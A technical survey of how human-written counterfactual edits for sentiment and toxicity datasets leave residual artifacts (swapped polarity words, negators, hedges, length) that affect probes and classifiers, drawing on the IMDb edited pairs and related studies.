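# Residual artifacts in human-written counterfactual edits for sentiment and toxicity

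## How annotators are asked to flip a label with small edits

A counterfactual edit is a small change that a person makes to a text so that the opposite label applies. For example, an editor might change some words in a review that pans a film so that it recommends the film instead. The first version is the original text, the second is the revised text, and together they form an edited pair. Researchers use edited pairs to test whether a language model represents a concept such as sentiment (whether the writer approves or disapproves) or toxicity (whether the text is abusive, hateful or sexist) separately from the words that usually go with it. How the editors make their changes affects what researchers can learn from the pairs.

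### Probes, and what high accuracy shows

At each layer, a language model represents a text as lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that researchers train to predict a label from these activations without changing the model. If h is the list of activations for a text, a linear probe computes w·h + b and predicts the positive label when the result exceeds zero. The weights w and the offset b are learned in training.

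*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes a toxicity probe. The language model answers a toxic prompt with up to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the researchers average the activations over the answer in each of 34 layers. An existing toxicity classifier scores the answer, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as toxic. The researchers then train a logistic regression to predict that label from one layer's averages, so the probe inherits whatever mistakes the classifier makes. For sentiment, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports a single direction in activation space. When the researchers added increasingly negative multiples of this direction while the model wrote, its completions became increasingly negative, which is evidence that the direction influences the sentiment of the output as well as predicting it.

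Without such an intervention, the argument for a probe rests entirely on its accuracy. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks whether a score of 87.8 is high or low, and compared with what. Individual words are one obvious possible explanation for a high score. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes could identify the token from the activations very well in the earliest layers, less well around the middle of the network, and somewhat better again in later layers. A sentiment probe could therefore score well with weights that respond to little besides "terrible" and "wonderful". The word "terrible" would then be a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in one dataset without being the concept, and that fails elsewhere, for instance on a glowing review of a film about a terrible war.

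To measure how well words alone predict a label, researchers compare the probe with a lexical baseline, a classifier given only which words occur. *Structured but Silent* (2026) makes this comparison for Llama 3.1 8B, using labels for the capabilities that a user's query calls for. The probe got all three parts of the label right for 94.0% of queries, and the baseline did so for 83.3%. On 220 queries with misleading surface cues, these scores fell to 60.5% and 38.6%. Words therefore accounted for most of the probe's score on the ordinary test, but the probe also used other information, since its lead over the baseline doubled on the misleading queries. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller gap for probes that flag malicious prompts. The probes scored above 98% on data like their training data, while classifiers that only counted words and short word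 sequences mostly scored above 95%.

Some evidence points the other way. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) examines probes that predict which relation a text expresses, and tests whether their errors follow words that merely accompany a relation, such as "bridge" with "crosses". Only 5.3% to 7.7% of the errors aligned strongly with such words. However, this result covers only errors. When the shortcut and the concept lead to the same answer, as they do for most predictions on an ordinary test set, a correct prediction doesn't show which one produced it.

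### Why edited pairs looked like a remedy

Film reviews contain many words that predict the label but have nothing to do with whether the reviewer liked the film. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, found that linear classifiers gave high weight to "romantic", "both" and "lives" as signs of a favourable review, and to "horror", "minutes" and "script" as signs of an unfavourable one. Drawing on the study of causality, they called an association spurious if changing one thing would not change the other. For example, turning a horror film into a romance would not make the reviewer like it more. They therefore asked people to edit reviews to change the reviewer's opinion while keeping the film's genre the same.

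A word that the editor leaves alone occurs in both the original text and the revised text, which carry opposite labels. Over a whole set of edited pairs, the word therefore appears equally often under "positive" and "negative". The probability of a positive label given that word is one half, so the word doesn't help predict the label. The same is true of the plot summary, the names of the actors and the reviewer's spelling. When Kaushik and colleagues trained linear classifiers on originals and revisions together, "horror" and "romantic" dropped out of the top predictors.

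People who build probes rely on the same reasoning, usually in the form of a subtraction. For each pair they take the activations of the positive text minus those of the negative text, and average the differences:

d = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Whatever the two texts share should cancel, and d should point along the concept. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives this rationale for pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", which share a template and differ in one content word. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) includes a similar recipe for an AI agent that builds probes on request: the sentences in a pair should differ only in the token that bears the concept, and the pairs should vary in structure so that the direction does not depend on one kind of sentence. The cancellation is only approximate because each layer mixes information between positions, so a changed adjective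 also alters the activations of unchanged words after it.

Templates give the researcher full control over how two sentences differ. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* always makes the false sentence by swapping a content word, never by inserting "not". That control isn't possible with a 150-word film review, so researchers who want natural text have to let an editor choose the words. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) uses human-edited restaurant reviews with GPT-2 and Llama 2. Each revised review differs from its original in the opinion of a single aspect (food, service, noise or ambiance).

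An edited pair can remove one set of shortcuts but introduce another. Whatever the editor leaves alone cancels in the difference d, but every change stays, whether or not it belongs to the concept. If editors tend to make texts negative by inserting "not", then d contains "not" as well as the disapproval. A regularity that comes from how people edit, rather than from the concept the label names, is an edit artifact.

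### The IMDb collection, step by step

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton started from a standard collection of 50,000 IMDb film reviews, split evenly between training and testing. They dropped the longest fifth to keep the editing manageable, which left 20,000 training reviews. They then drew 2,500 of these at random, half positive and half negative.

They hired the editors on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and admitted only US residents with at least 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 97%. Across the whole project, which also covered a task on whether one sentence follows from another, 713 people took part and 518 of them contributed edits to the final data. Two workers received each review, with three instructions:

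- the new, opposite label must apply to the revised review
- the review must remain coherent
- the worker must make no unnecessary changes.

A revision took roughly five minutes in the pilot runs and paid $0.65, or $7.80 an hour. The researchers timed the tasks to ensure that everyone earned more than the federal minimum wage. Pay was per revision, so workers who found a quick way to flip a review's sentiment earned more per hour than those who thought longer about each one. The paper does not discuss whether this influenced the edits, but it could plausibly have encouraged workers to rely on a few types of edit that worked reliably.

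Over four weeks the researchers read every revised review themselves and rejected about 2%, either because the sentiment had not changed or because the text was spam. They were enforcing the first instruction, and the paper mentions no rejections for clumsy wording or for edits that were not needed to flip the label. Neither revision passed for 60 of the originals. For each of the remaining 2,440, the researchers picked one approved revision at random, and they divided the resulting pairs into 1,707 for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing. For the sentence task, they hired separate workers to verify the labels, three to a pair.

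Most classifiers trained only on the original reviews did far worse on the revised ones. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) argue in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* that crowd workers are the wrong people to write such edits, because the people who built a dataset understand what it should test and find this hard to convey to non-experts. Their alternative is the contrast set, a test set of edited pairs usually written by researchers who know the task. They also wanted editors to work without a model, because editors who see a model's outputs drift towards its particular weaknesses.

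For IMDb they used the same reviews, 100 from the validation set and all 488 from the test set, so that anyone could compare the two groups of editors. Three annotators wrote and checked the new revisions in about 70 hours, or about seven minutes per review. The revised reviews also had to stay factually consistent. In one example, a viewer with high hopes for a film was "extremely tolerant" and felt "quite sick by the end"; the revision changes this to "extremely amused" and "quite happy". The first sentence, which mentions that the film got a bad review in a newspaper, is unchanged.

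The labels in this set appear to be sound. Team members who had not written the edits labelled a sample of at least 100 pairs and got 94.3% of the originals and 93.9% of the revisions right. But experts also have writing habits, and only three of them wrote these edits. Gardner and colleagues list the writing styles of small groups of annotators among the known sources of bias in datasets. If one of the three liked to write "horrendous", that habit would affect a larger share of the test set than the habits of any single worker among several hundred could.

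### Eight kinds of edit

After reading through the crowd workers' revisions, Kaushik and colleagues described eight common patterns. Editors

- recast a fact as something hoped for
- suggest sarcasm
- insert modifiers
- replace modifiers
- insert whole phrases
- diminish a claim with qualifiers
- state the same point from a different perspective
- change a numerical rating.

In an example of the first pattern, an editor changes a film world that "is fantastic" to one that "is supposed to be fantastic". Another editor suggests sarcasm by putting "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks and adding "who are they kidding?". A third raises the rating from three stars out of ten to eight and changes the "worst" scene to the "wildest".

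These edits change a text in different ways. Replacing a modifier typically exchanges one polarity word, meaning a word like "great" or "terrible" that carries praise or blame by itself, for another. "Supposed to be" keeps the polarity word and adds a hedge, a phrase that weakens the claim. The quotation marks leave every word of the praise in place. A model that represents sentiment well should detect the change in all these cases, whereas a lexical baseline can easily detect the first kind but hardly ever the last. How difficult a set of edited pairs is for a model therefore depends on the mix of edit types, and the list of eight does not give their frequencies. In seven of the eight printed examples, the editor makes a favourable review unfavourable, and only the changed rating goes in the other direction, although the sample contained equal numbers of positive and negative reviews.

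### How often editors use each strategy

In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) reported frequencies, though for broader categories. They used the IMDb pairs for sentiment and two other collections for sexism and hate speech, whose annotators were also told to flip the label with minimal changes. From each pair they extracted the words that the editor had added or deleted, and matched them against lists of affect words (broadly, polarity words), negators such as "not" and "never", hedges, gender words and terms for social identities. They counted a match on a list as a use of that strategy.

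| Concept | Words added or deleted | Share of edited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Affect words | 0.98 |
| Sentiment | Negation | 0.75 |
| Sentiment | Hedges | 0.39 |
| Sexism | Gender words | 0.79 |
| Sexism | Affect words | 0.18 |
| Sexism | Negation | 0.10 |
| Hate speech | Affect words | 0.55 |
| Hate speech | Identity terms | 0.23 |
| Hate speech | Negation | 0.16 |

One pair can count under several strategies, so the shares for a concept need not add up to one. For sentiment they add up to 2.12. At least 73% of the sentiment pairs matched both the affect list and the negation list, because those shares are 0.98 and 0.75, which add up to 1.73. For hate speech the three shares add up to 0.94, so at least 6% of the pairs matched none of these lists.

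The high sentiment figures are partly due to length. Film reviews are long, so an editor has to change many words to reverse the sentiment, and each change is another chance to match a word list. A review in which the editor swapped nine polarity words and happened to delete one "not" counts under negation just as much as one reversed by inserting a single "not". The 0.75 for negation in sentiment therefore means that a negator was added or removed in three quarters of the review pairs. Comparing it with the 0.10 in sexism does not show that editors of reviews favor negation seven times as much. The figure still matters for a probe, which can use the negator whatever the editor's reason for changing it.

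Sen and colleagues checked 100 pairs by hand and found the automatic categories correct for 89. This is accurate enough for the large contrasts in the table, such as gender words in sexism against affect words in sentiment. The smallest entries are less reliable because they are about the same size as the error rate. Word lists also miss some kinds of edits, a problem that checking 100 pairs cannot resolve. Two of the eight patterns above, changing the star rating and putting quotation marks around a word of praise, can flip a review without adding or deleting any listed word.

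The table shows that flipping a label requires different edits for different concepts. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) distinguishes construct-driven edits, which change the concept itself, for example by altering the gendered terms in a sexist sentence, from construct-agnostic edits, which use a general device such as inserting a negation. For sentiment, polarity words carry the concept, and nearly every pair involves them. For sexism, edits usually target words that express no judgement, such as "woman", but the presence or absence of that word may still be a strong predictor of the label in these pairs.

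### "Minimal" does not pick out one edit

The instruction to avoid unnecessary changes does not determine which words an editor changes. Kaushik and colleagues had two revisions of most reviews, and compared the positions in the original where each editor had replaced or inserted something. The average Jaccard similarity, which is the number of positions both editors edited divided by the number at least one of them edited, was 25.5%.

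| Length of review (tokens) | Replacements | Insertions | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 35.6% | 27.7% | 41.6% |
| 51–100 | 25.7% | 20.8% | 32.7% |
| 101–150 | 20.0% | 14.4% | 26.3% |
| 151–200 | 17.2% | 12.2% | 23.4% |
| 201–250 | 15.0% | 11.0% | 21.6% |
| 251–300 | 14.8% | 11.5% | 20.3% |
| 301–329 | 11.6% | 7.6% | 16.2% |
| All | 19.3% | 14.3% | 25.5% |

If two editors each changed ten positions, about four would be the same on average, with about six in the shortest reviews and fewer than three in the longest. This decline makes sense because a two-sentence review expresses its opinion in only one or two places, which leaves editors little choice. In a long review that praises the acting, the script and the ending separately, one editor may turn all three into complaints while the other adds a sentence at the end that outweighs the praise.

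The combined figure is higher than either of its components in every row, which suggests that the editors often agreed on where to edit but not how, with one replacing a word where the other inserted one. Even the combined figure overstates agreement in one respect, because it measures only the positions of edits. Two editors who both strike out "captivating" count as agreeing even if one writes "dull" and the other "overrated".

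Nobody told the editors what to minimise, which is part of the problem. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) later measured minimality as the number of tokens inserted, deleted or substituted, and separately used a sentence-embedding model to measure how close the original and edited texts are in meaning. The two measures can diverge. Inserting one "not" is about the smallest possible edit by token count, but it may reverse the review's main point.

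Because the instruction permits so many different edits, the choice among them depends on the editor's habits. In the IMDb set it also depends partly on chance, because the researchers kept one of the two revisions at random. If they had kept the other revision each time, about six in ten of the edited positions would have been elsewhere in the review.

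## Swapped polarity words and how they concentrate the label

The quickest way to reverse a review's sentiment is to swap one polarity word for another, such as "great" for "terrible". Word counts by Sen and colleagues showed that nearly all the edited pairs of film reviews involve polarity words. The editors worked separately but drew on the same small vocabulary of praise and blame, so a few frequent words can predict the label better in the revised reviews than in the originals.

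In an invented example, "great" occurs in 40 of 100 favourable reviews and 20 of 100 unfavourable ones, since a reviewer can dislike a film and still call its lead actor great. Two thirds of the reviews containing the word are therefore favourable. Editors then reverse the sentiment of all 200 reviews. When they make the favourable reviews unfavourable, they remove "great" from 35 of the 40, so 5 still contain it. When they make the unfavourable reviews favourable, they keep the word in the 20 and add it to 30 others, so 50 contain it. Of the 55 revised reviews with "great", 50 (91%) are favourable, so the word predicts the label much better than it did before editing, though its meaning has not changed.

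### The words that editors insert and remove

Kaushik and colleagues list the ten words that their crowd workers most often removed and inserted in each direction. The table separates words of praise and blame from the rest.

| Edit | Words of praise or blame | Other words |
|---|---|---|
| Removed to make a review negative | great, good, love | movie, film, story, like, really, would, see |
| Inserted to make a review negative | bad | movie, film, story, one, like, would, really, even, see |
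| Removed to make a review positive | bad, worst, waste | nothing, never, even, much, little, would, like |
| Inserted to make a review positive | great, good, best, amazing, better | even, well, much, many, watch |

Editors who made a review positive relied heavily on "great", "good", "best", "amazing" and "better". When editors made a review negative, "bad" was the only clearly negative word among the ten most frequent insertions. Seven of those ten, including "movie", "film" and "story", are also among the ten most frequent removals, probably because editors rewrote whole phrases and reused the ordinary words in them. Editors may have used a few common words for praise but many different words for disapproval, such as "predictable" and "mind numbing", each too rare to make the list.

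The lists rank the words but give no counts, so they can't show how well these words predict the label. They also lack very common words such as "the" and "not", presumably because the researchers filtered them out.

In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020), two students went through the vocabulary of the same film reviews and marked 282 words that would help determine a review's label, all else being equal. A program then replaced every marked word in the original training reviews with an antonym and reversed the label. The researchers trained a logistic regression whose only input was which words occur, and tested it on the reviews that people had revised.

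Trained only on the original reviews, this classifier got 61.5% of the revised reviews right. Adding the program's crude swaps raised the score to 85.7%, and adding the human revisions instead raised it to 86.9%. A list of fewer than 300 words therefore produced about 95% of the gain that came from 1,707 human edits, and the gain levelled off after about 100 words.

The result was different for an LSTM, a neural network that reads the words in order. Its score rose from 70.0% to 80.3% with the swaps and to 86.7% with the human revisions, so the word list produced only about 60% of the gain from the human revisions. The human edits evidently contain more than swapped words, but a classifier that ignores word order can hardly use the rest.

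The swaps also changed the logistic regression's weights. In Wang and Culotta's examples, the weight of "awesome" rose from 0.58 to 1.84, "terrible" fell from −1.28 to −2.34, and "movie" went from −0.24 to almost zero. On the full-length reviews, strengthening the weights on polarity words did more to correct the classifier's earlier mistakes than weakening the weights on other words.

### Revised reviews are easier for a classifier that counts words

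In 2019, Kaushik and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on the original reviews, the revised reviews, or both, and tested each on both kinds of review. The support vector machine (SVM) and Naive Bayes use only how often each word occurs, so they serve as lexical baselines. The Bi-LSTM and the ELMo-LSTM process words in order. BERT is a language model that was trained on a large amount of other text before the researchers trained it on the reviews. The table gives the percentage of test reviews that each classifier labeled correctly.

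| Classifier | Trained on originals, tested on originals | Trained on originals, tested on revisions | Trained on revisions, tested on revisions | Trained on revisions, tested on originals | Trained on both, tested on originals | Trained on both, tested on revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 80.0 | 51.0 | 91.2 | 58.3 | 83.7 | 87.3 |
| Naive Bayes | 74.9 | 47.3 | 88.7 | 50.9 | 86.1 | 91.2 |
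| ELMo-LSTM | 81.9 | 66.7 | 82.0 | 63.8 | 85.0 | 92.0 |
| Bi-LSTM | 79.3 | 55.7 | 89.1 | 62.5 | 81.5 | 92.0 |
| BERT | 87.4 | 82.2 | 90.8 | 80.4 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

Training and testing on revised reviews instead of original ones cut the SVM's error rate by more than half, from 20.0% to 8.8%. The error rate fell from 25.1% to 11.3% for Naive Bayes, but only from 12.6% to 9.2% for BERT. Revised reviews are thus considerably easier than natural ones for a classifier that counts words. The SVM was even slightly more accurate than BERT on the revised reviews, after being 7.4 points less accurate on the originals.

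The ELMo-LSTM shows no such gain, but this may be a copying error, because *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) gives the same two scores, 82.0 and 63.8, for a different network.

### Context words change sides

The accuracy of the SVM trained on the original reviews fell to 51.0% on the revisions, about what guessing would give. "Great" is praise in both kinds of review, but the words that editors left unchanged caused the classifier to fail.

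An SVM of this kind adds up a weight for every word in the review. Let p be the total weight of the words the editor will change and c the total weight of the words the editor will keep. The classifier predicts "positive" when p + c is above zero. In a typical favourable original, both p and c are positive. The editor changes p to roughly −p and leaves c unchanged, so the revised review scores about −p + c. The classifier predicts "negative" only if p is larger than c. An accuracy near 50% means this happened about half the time, so the unedited words had roughly as much total weight as the edited ones.

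"Romantic" is associated with positive reviews in the originals but negative ones in the revisions, because editors reversed the verdict and left the word in place. "Horror" shifts from negative to positive. A classifier trained only on revisions learns these reversed associations, which helps explain why the SVM scored just 58.3% on the originals. Training on a larger set of 19,000 original reviews did not solve the problem. The SVM then reached 87.8% on originals but only 60.9% on revisions, and Naive Bayes got 42.8% on revisions, which is worse than guessing.

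Unedited words, whose association with the label reverses in the revisions, also contribute to the 91.2% accuracy, but they can't explain why revisions are easier to classify than originals. If 60% of the originals containing an unedited word are positive, then 40% of the revisions containing it are positive, so the word is equally informative in both. The extra accuracy on revisions must come from what the editors changed.

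The last two columns support this. When a classifier learns from both halves, the unedited words cancel out. A network that could distinguish revisions from originals might still use those words by reversing their meaning for one half. The SVM and Naive Bayes cannot, because they only add up word weights. All five classifiers still scored higher on the revisions than on the originals, by 3.6 points for the SVM, 5.1 for Naive Bayes and 6.6 for BERT.

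Editors might also have expressed a clearer opinion than ordinary reviewers, who digress and change their minds. If so, people would also find the revisions easier to label. People labelled originals and revisions about equally well in the expert-written contrast set, which counts against this explanation, but the crowd workers' revisions may differ. The two follow-ups from 2020 use no classifier more advanced than BERT and Longformer, a similar model for longer texts, so they do not show how much a current language model would gain from revised text.

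### A significance test for single words

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) offer a way to find the words that carry the label. They make the strict assumption that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should reveal anything about the label by itself. If two labels are equally common, the texts containing any given word should then be split evenly between them. A word is an artifact in their sense if the split differs from even by more than chance would explain.

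To test a word, let n be the number of texts that contain it, p̂ the share of them with a given label, and p₀ the expected share. Then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Suppose a word occurs in 100 texts, 80 of them negative. Its negative share is 0.8 against an expected 0.5, the standard error is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, and z is 0.3/0.05 = 6. Among the thousands of words in a dataset, some will look lopsided by chance, so the researchers set a strict threshold. For a collection with 28,000 distinct words, they divided a significance level of 0.01 by 28,000, which corresponds to a z of about 5, so the word in this example passes.

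The z-score depends on both how often the word occurs and how unevenly it is split between the labels. If it had occurred in only 10 texts, 8 of them negative, z would be 1.9 and the word would not count as an artifact. A word that occurs in 10,000 texts, 55% of them negative, has a z of 10. Frequent words with a slight lean can therefore count as artifacts, although a ranking by percentage alone would miss them.

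Gardner, Merrill and colleagues model the bias as coming from a writer who draws texts from an unbiased supply and rejects some. If the writer discards a fraction r of the positive texts that contain a certain word, the negative share among the remaining texts with that word is 1/(2 − r). The 80% in the example corresponds to discarding three quarters of those positive texts (r = 0.75). Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help, because the share stays at 80% while z grows with the square root of n.

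They then tested whether small edits remove such artifacts, using the expert-written contrast sets for IMDb and for BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions about short passages. In BoolQ, many words were significantly associated with "yes" in the original questions, and almost none were in the edited ones. In IMDb, the edits made no apparent difference.

The explanation depends on edit sensitivity, which Gardner, Merrill and colleagues define as the probability that an edit changed the label, given that a certain word occurs in the edited text. They prove that, under strong independence assumptions, edits remove a word's bias if this probability is one half. The median was 0.43 in BoolQ, where many edits left the answer the same, and exactly 1 for every word in IMDb, where every edit reversed the label. Flipping every label reverses a word's bias without reducing it. A word that leaned 60%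 towards "positive" leans 60% towards "negative" afterwards, as "romantic" did.

This result is limited evidence about swapped polarity words. The IMDb comparison is between two plots, and it covers a few hundred reviews edited by three experts rather than the crowd workers' revisions. It also covers only the edited reviews, whereas training on originals and revisions together cancels the correlation between unedited words and the label. The correlation remains for "great" and "terrible", because each is associated with the same label in both the originals and the revisions.

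### Whether a polarity word is an artifact at all

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues accept that "amazing" in a film review is an artifact by the standard of the test. The word can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader does not decide on it alone. They grant that someone who only wants an accurate classifier of film reviews should use the word, but they object to treating the resulting accuracy as evidence of understanding.

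Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this standard treats two different kinds of correlation as the same. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with positive reviews, "pizza" because most reviewers like it. But a reviewer could easily dislike pizza, and is unlikely to use "amazing" as an insult. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" can reverse it, so the label depends causally on the adjective and not on the topic.

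Eisenstein also works out when an adjective would be uninformative about the label. In sentences that either assert or negate an adjective, such as "was delicious" and "wasn't delicious", the word "delicious" is uninformative only if "was delicious" is as common among positive reviews as "wasn't delicious" is among negative ones. If 90% of positive reviews assert a word of praise, then 90% of negative reviews must negate one, which makes the negator a strong predictor of the label. The adjective and the negator are both uninformative only if writers use negation exactly half the time under each label. Hardly any natural collection of text would meet this condition, so a correlation with the label does not by itself make a word spurious. Someone has to judge, from knowledge of the language and the task, whether the label depends on the word.

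*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) takes a position in between, using two probabilities to describe how a word relates to the label. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label changes if another suitable word replaces it. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text with the opposite label flips that label. A director's name scores low on both and is irrelevant to the label. A negator is often necessary but seldom sufficient, because its effect depends on what it negates. A good model has to use words like negators, and goes wrong only if it ignores the rest of the sentence.

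Whether a polarity word is necessary or sufficient for the label depends on the text. In the two-word review "Fantastic film", the adjective is necessary and nearly sufficient. In a long review with nine words of praise, replacing one of them rarely changes the label, and neither does inserting one into a long complaint. The measured probabilities of necessity and sufficiency would then be low, even though the word is still relevant. In their work on sentence pairs with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, Joshi and colleagues found that removing a necessary feature from the model's internal representation considerably reduced its performance. Erasing every trace of polarity words before training a sentiment probe could therefore remove part of the concept along with the shortcut.

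### Adding noise to the edited words

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues argue that the words people edit are the ones that matter. In their simple linear model, the label y depends on a causal feature x₁, and a second feature x₂ is correlated with x₁ only because the two share a cause. A regression on both features gives x₁ its true weight a and x₂ a weight of zero. If x₁ is measured with error, its weight shrinks to a/(1 + λ), where λ grows with the error, and x₂ gets a nonzero weight. They argue that a network trained on limited text represents the text imperfectly, which acts like measurement error and makes the network rely on context.

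If edited words correspond to x₁, replacing them with random words in the training data should push a classifier towards context words and make it less accurate on other kinds of text. Replacing the unedited words should have the opposite effect. To test this, the researchers took the 1,707 original training reviews and replaced between 0% and 100% of the words that editors had changed with random words from the vocabulary. In a separate run they did the same to the unedited words. They repeated the process five times and tested the classifiers on film reviews, Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews. They balanced the labels in the last three sets, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table compares 0% replacement with 100%.

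| Test set | SVM: no noise | SVM: edited words replaced | SVM: unedited words replaced | BERT: no noise | BERT: edited words replaced | BERT: unedited words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 87.8 | 76.7 | 78.0 | 87.4 | 69.0 | 71.3 |
| Revised film reviews | 51.8 | 17.1 | 74.3 | 82.2 | 31.8 | 81.0 |
| Amazon | 73.2 | 46.5 | 76.9 | 76.2 | 56.1 | 61.8 |
| Twitter | 62.5 | 50.1 | 66.4 | 76.4 | 52.6 | 58.7 |
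| Yelp | 79.9 | 51.5 | 81.4 | 83.7 | 52.3 | 70.1 |

The SVM behaved as predicted. Without the edited words, it still classified 76.7% of the original film reviews correctly, but it did no better than guessing on Yelp. It got only 17.1% of the revised reviews right, so it was mostly predicting the label each review had before the edit, as expected if it had learned from words like "romantic". Without the unedited words, it improved on all three outside collections, and its accuracy on the revisions rose from 51.8% to 74.3%.

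BERT fits the prediction less well. Replacing all the unedited words lowered its Yelp score by 13.6 points, whereas the simple model would suggest a gain. Replacing the edited words lowered it by 31.4 points, even though reviews contain fewer edited words than unedited ones. When only 10% of the unedited words were replaced, the score rose slightly, to 85.4%. The drop when all of them were replaced may simply reflect that BERT had to learn from reviews made mostly of random words.

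A second set of film reviews, in which people had highlighted the important words instead of editing them, gave weaker support. The SVM's Yelp score fell by 16.9 points when the highlighted words were replaced and by 14.6 when the other words were. Automatic methods for choosing the important words did worse than editors. When the researchers used a neural network's attention weights to choose which words to scramble, the SVM's Yelp score fell only from 79.9% to 75.9%.

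The SVM's starting score of 87.8% conflicts with the 80.0% reported elsewhere in the same paper for an SVM trained on the same reviews. All the SVM's scores on film reviews in the noise experiment match whole numbers of correct answers out of 245, the size of the validation set, so the researchers may have used that set instead of the 488-review test set. This would change the starting score but not the contrast between the two kinds of noise.

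The experiment is good evidence that edited words predict sentiment across different kinds of text. "Terrible" is as negative in a restaurant review as in a film review, whereas "horror" has no bearing on the quality of the food. Training on edited pairs also supports this. An SVM trained on pairs classified 85.6% of Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 81.9% for one trained on the same number of original reviews.

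### What this means for a probe

A cue that works on Yelp can still be a single word. The SVM represents sentiment only as a list of word weights, yet it classifies 91.2% of revised reviews correctly. A probe that gets 90% right on the same reviews therefore doesn't show that the language model represents anything more than the presence of "great" and "bad". The noise experiment can't determine whether it does, because it identifies the words a classifier needs but doesn't test whether the classifier combines them correctly. It would give much the same result for a model that understood every review as for one that only counted positive words.

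The two sides of the dispute are thus answering different questions. Someone who wants a classifier that works on new products has good reason to treat "terrible" as a core feature of sentiment, but someone who wants evidence that a model represents sentiment apart from the words has to treat it as a possible shortcut. The word's meaning is part of the concept of sentiment, while the edit artifact is how regularly the editing places the word under one label.

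Concentration can also make a model ignore useful evidence. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses the case where editors change only some of the features that really determine the label. A model trained on the pairs then relies only on the edited features. If those features are weak enough, it makes more errors than a model trained without edited pairs.

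Suppose a reviewer calls a film terrible and mentions looking at his watch every ten minutes. If an editor changes "terrible" to "great" but overlooks the watch, the same sign of boredom appears under both labels. A probe built from the difference between the two texts will then give the watch little or no weight, although it clearly shows a human reader what the reviewer thought.

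## Added negators, hedges and changes in length

An editor can reverse a review's sentiment without changing its words of praise. The editor can put "not" in front of the praise, weaken it with a hedge, undercut it with a clause in brackets, or make it sarcastic with quotation marks. Most of these edits also change the text's length, so length can become a cue to the label.

### Negators

Schmaltz (2019), in *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels*, quotes a revision that turns "Highly, hugely recommended!" into "Highly, hugely not recommended!". A word-counting classifier adds the weight of "not" to the weight of "recommended", so it gets the revision right only if "not" has a negative weight large enough to outweigh the praise. But "not bad" is mild praise, and the classifier would need a positive weight for "not" to get that right. A word-counting classifier that gives "recommended"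 a positive weight and "bad" a negative one must therefore get at least one of the negated phrases wrong.

Adding one "not" to a long review also has little effect on the total score. Kaushik and colleagues' linear classifiers used TF-IDF, which multiplies a word's count in a text by a factor that shrinks as more texts contain the word. Because "not" is common, adding one changes the score less than adding a rare word with the same learned weight.

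Negators still seem somewhat useful to models that count words. For each logistic regression in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, an automatic search chose among 36 combinations of settings. One setting was whether to keep all words, drop a standard list of common words, or drop that list except for negators. For sentiment, the search kept negators in four of the five models, including the one trained only on original reviews. This is weak evidence, since the chosen setting may have performed only slightly better than the alternatives.

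Models such as BERT represent each word partly from its neighbours, so they can represent "recommended" differently after "not". But training on edited pairs does not ensure that they handle negators well. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* tested this with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from a first (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers sorted human edits by type, trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, and tested it on the others. Each training set had 1,400 examples, and the table gives average accuracy over five runs.

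| Training data | Tested on swapped words | Tested on insertions | Tested on deletions | Tested on changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 65.8 | 69.3 |
| Swapped words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 61.8 | 66.0 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 69.8 | 55.0 |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 70.2 | 66.8 |

RoBERTa was most accurate on changed negation after training on unedited examples. Training on insertions instead lowered its accuracy by 14 points. The other two drops, of about 3 points, are no larger than the variation between runs. The model could evidently learn to handle negators, but it needed edits that involved them. The inference data had too few negation edits to train on, but a collection of yes/no questions had enough. Including 683 of them in the training set for that collection raised accuracy on changed negation from 62.6% to 72.9%, while accuracy on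 swapped words stayed about the same (65.8% before, 63.2% after).

### Hedges, brackets and quotation marks

When an editor changes "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic", a classifier that counts words still gives "fantastic" its full positive weight. It can classify the revision correctly only if it has learned a negative weight for "supposed", which could happen if many editors use the phrase. That weight would be a shortcut, and it would also lower the score of a review that praises the film for "a twist nobody was supposed to see coming". For a model that uses context, this revision is harder to classify than one that adds "not", because it only implies that the film disappointed.

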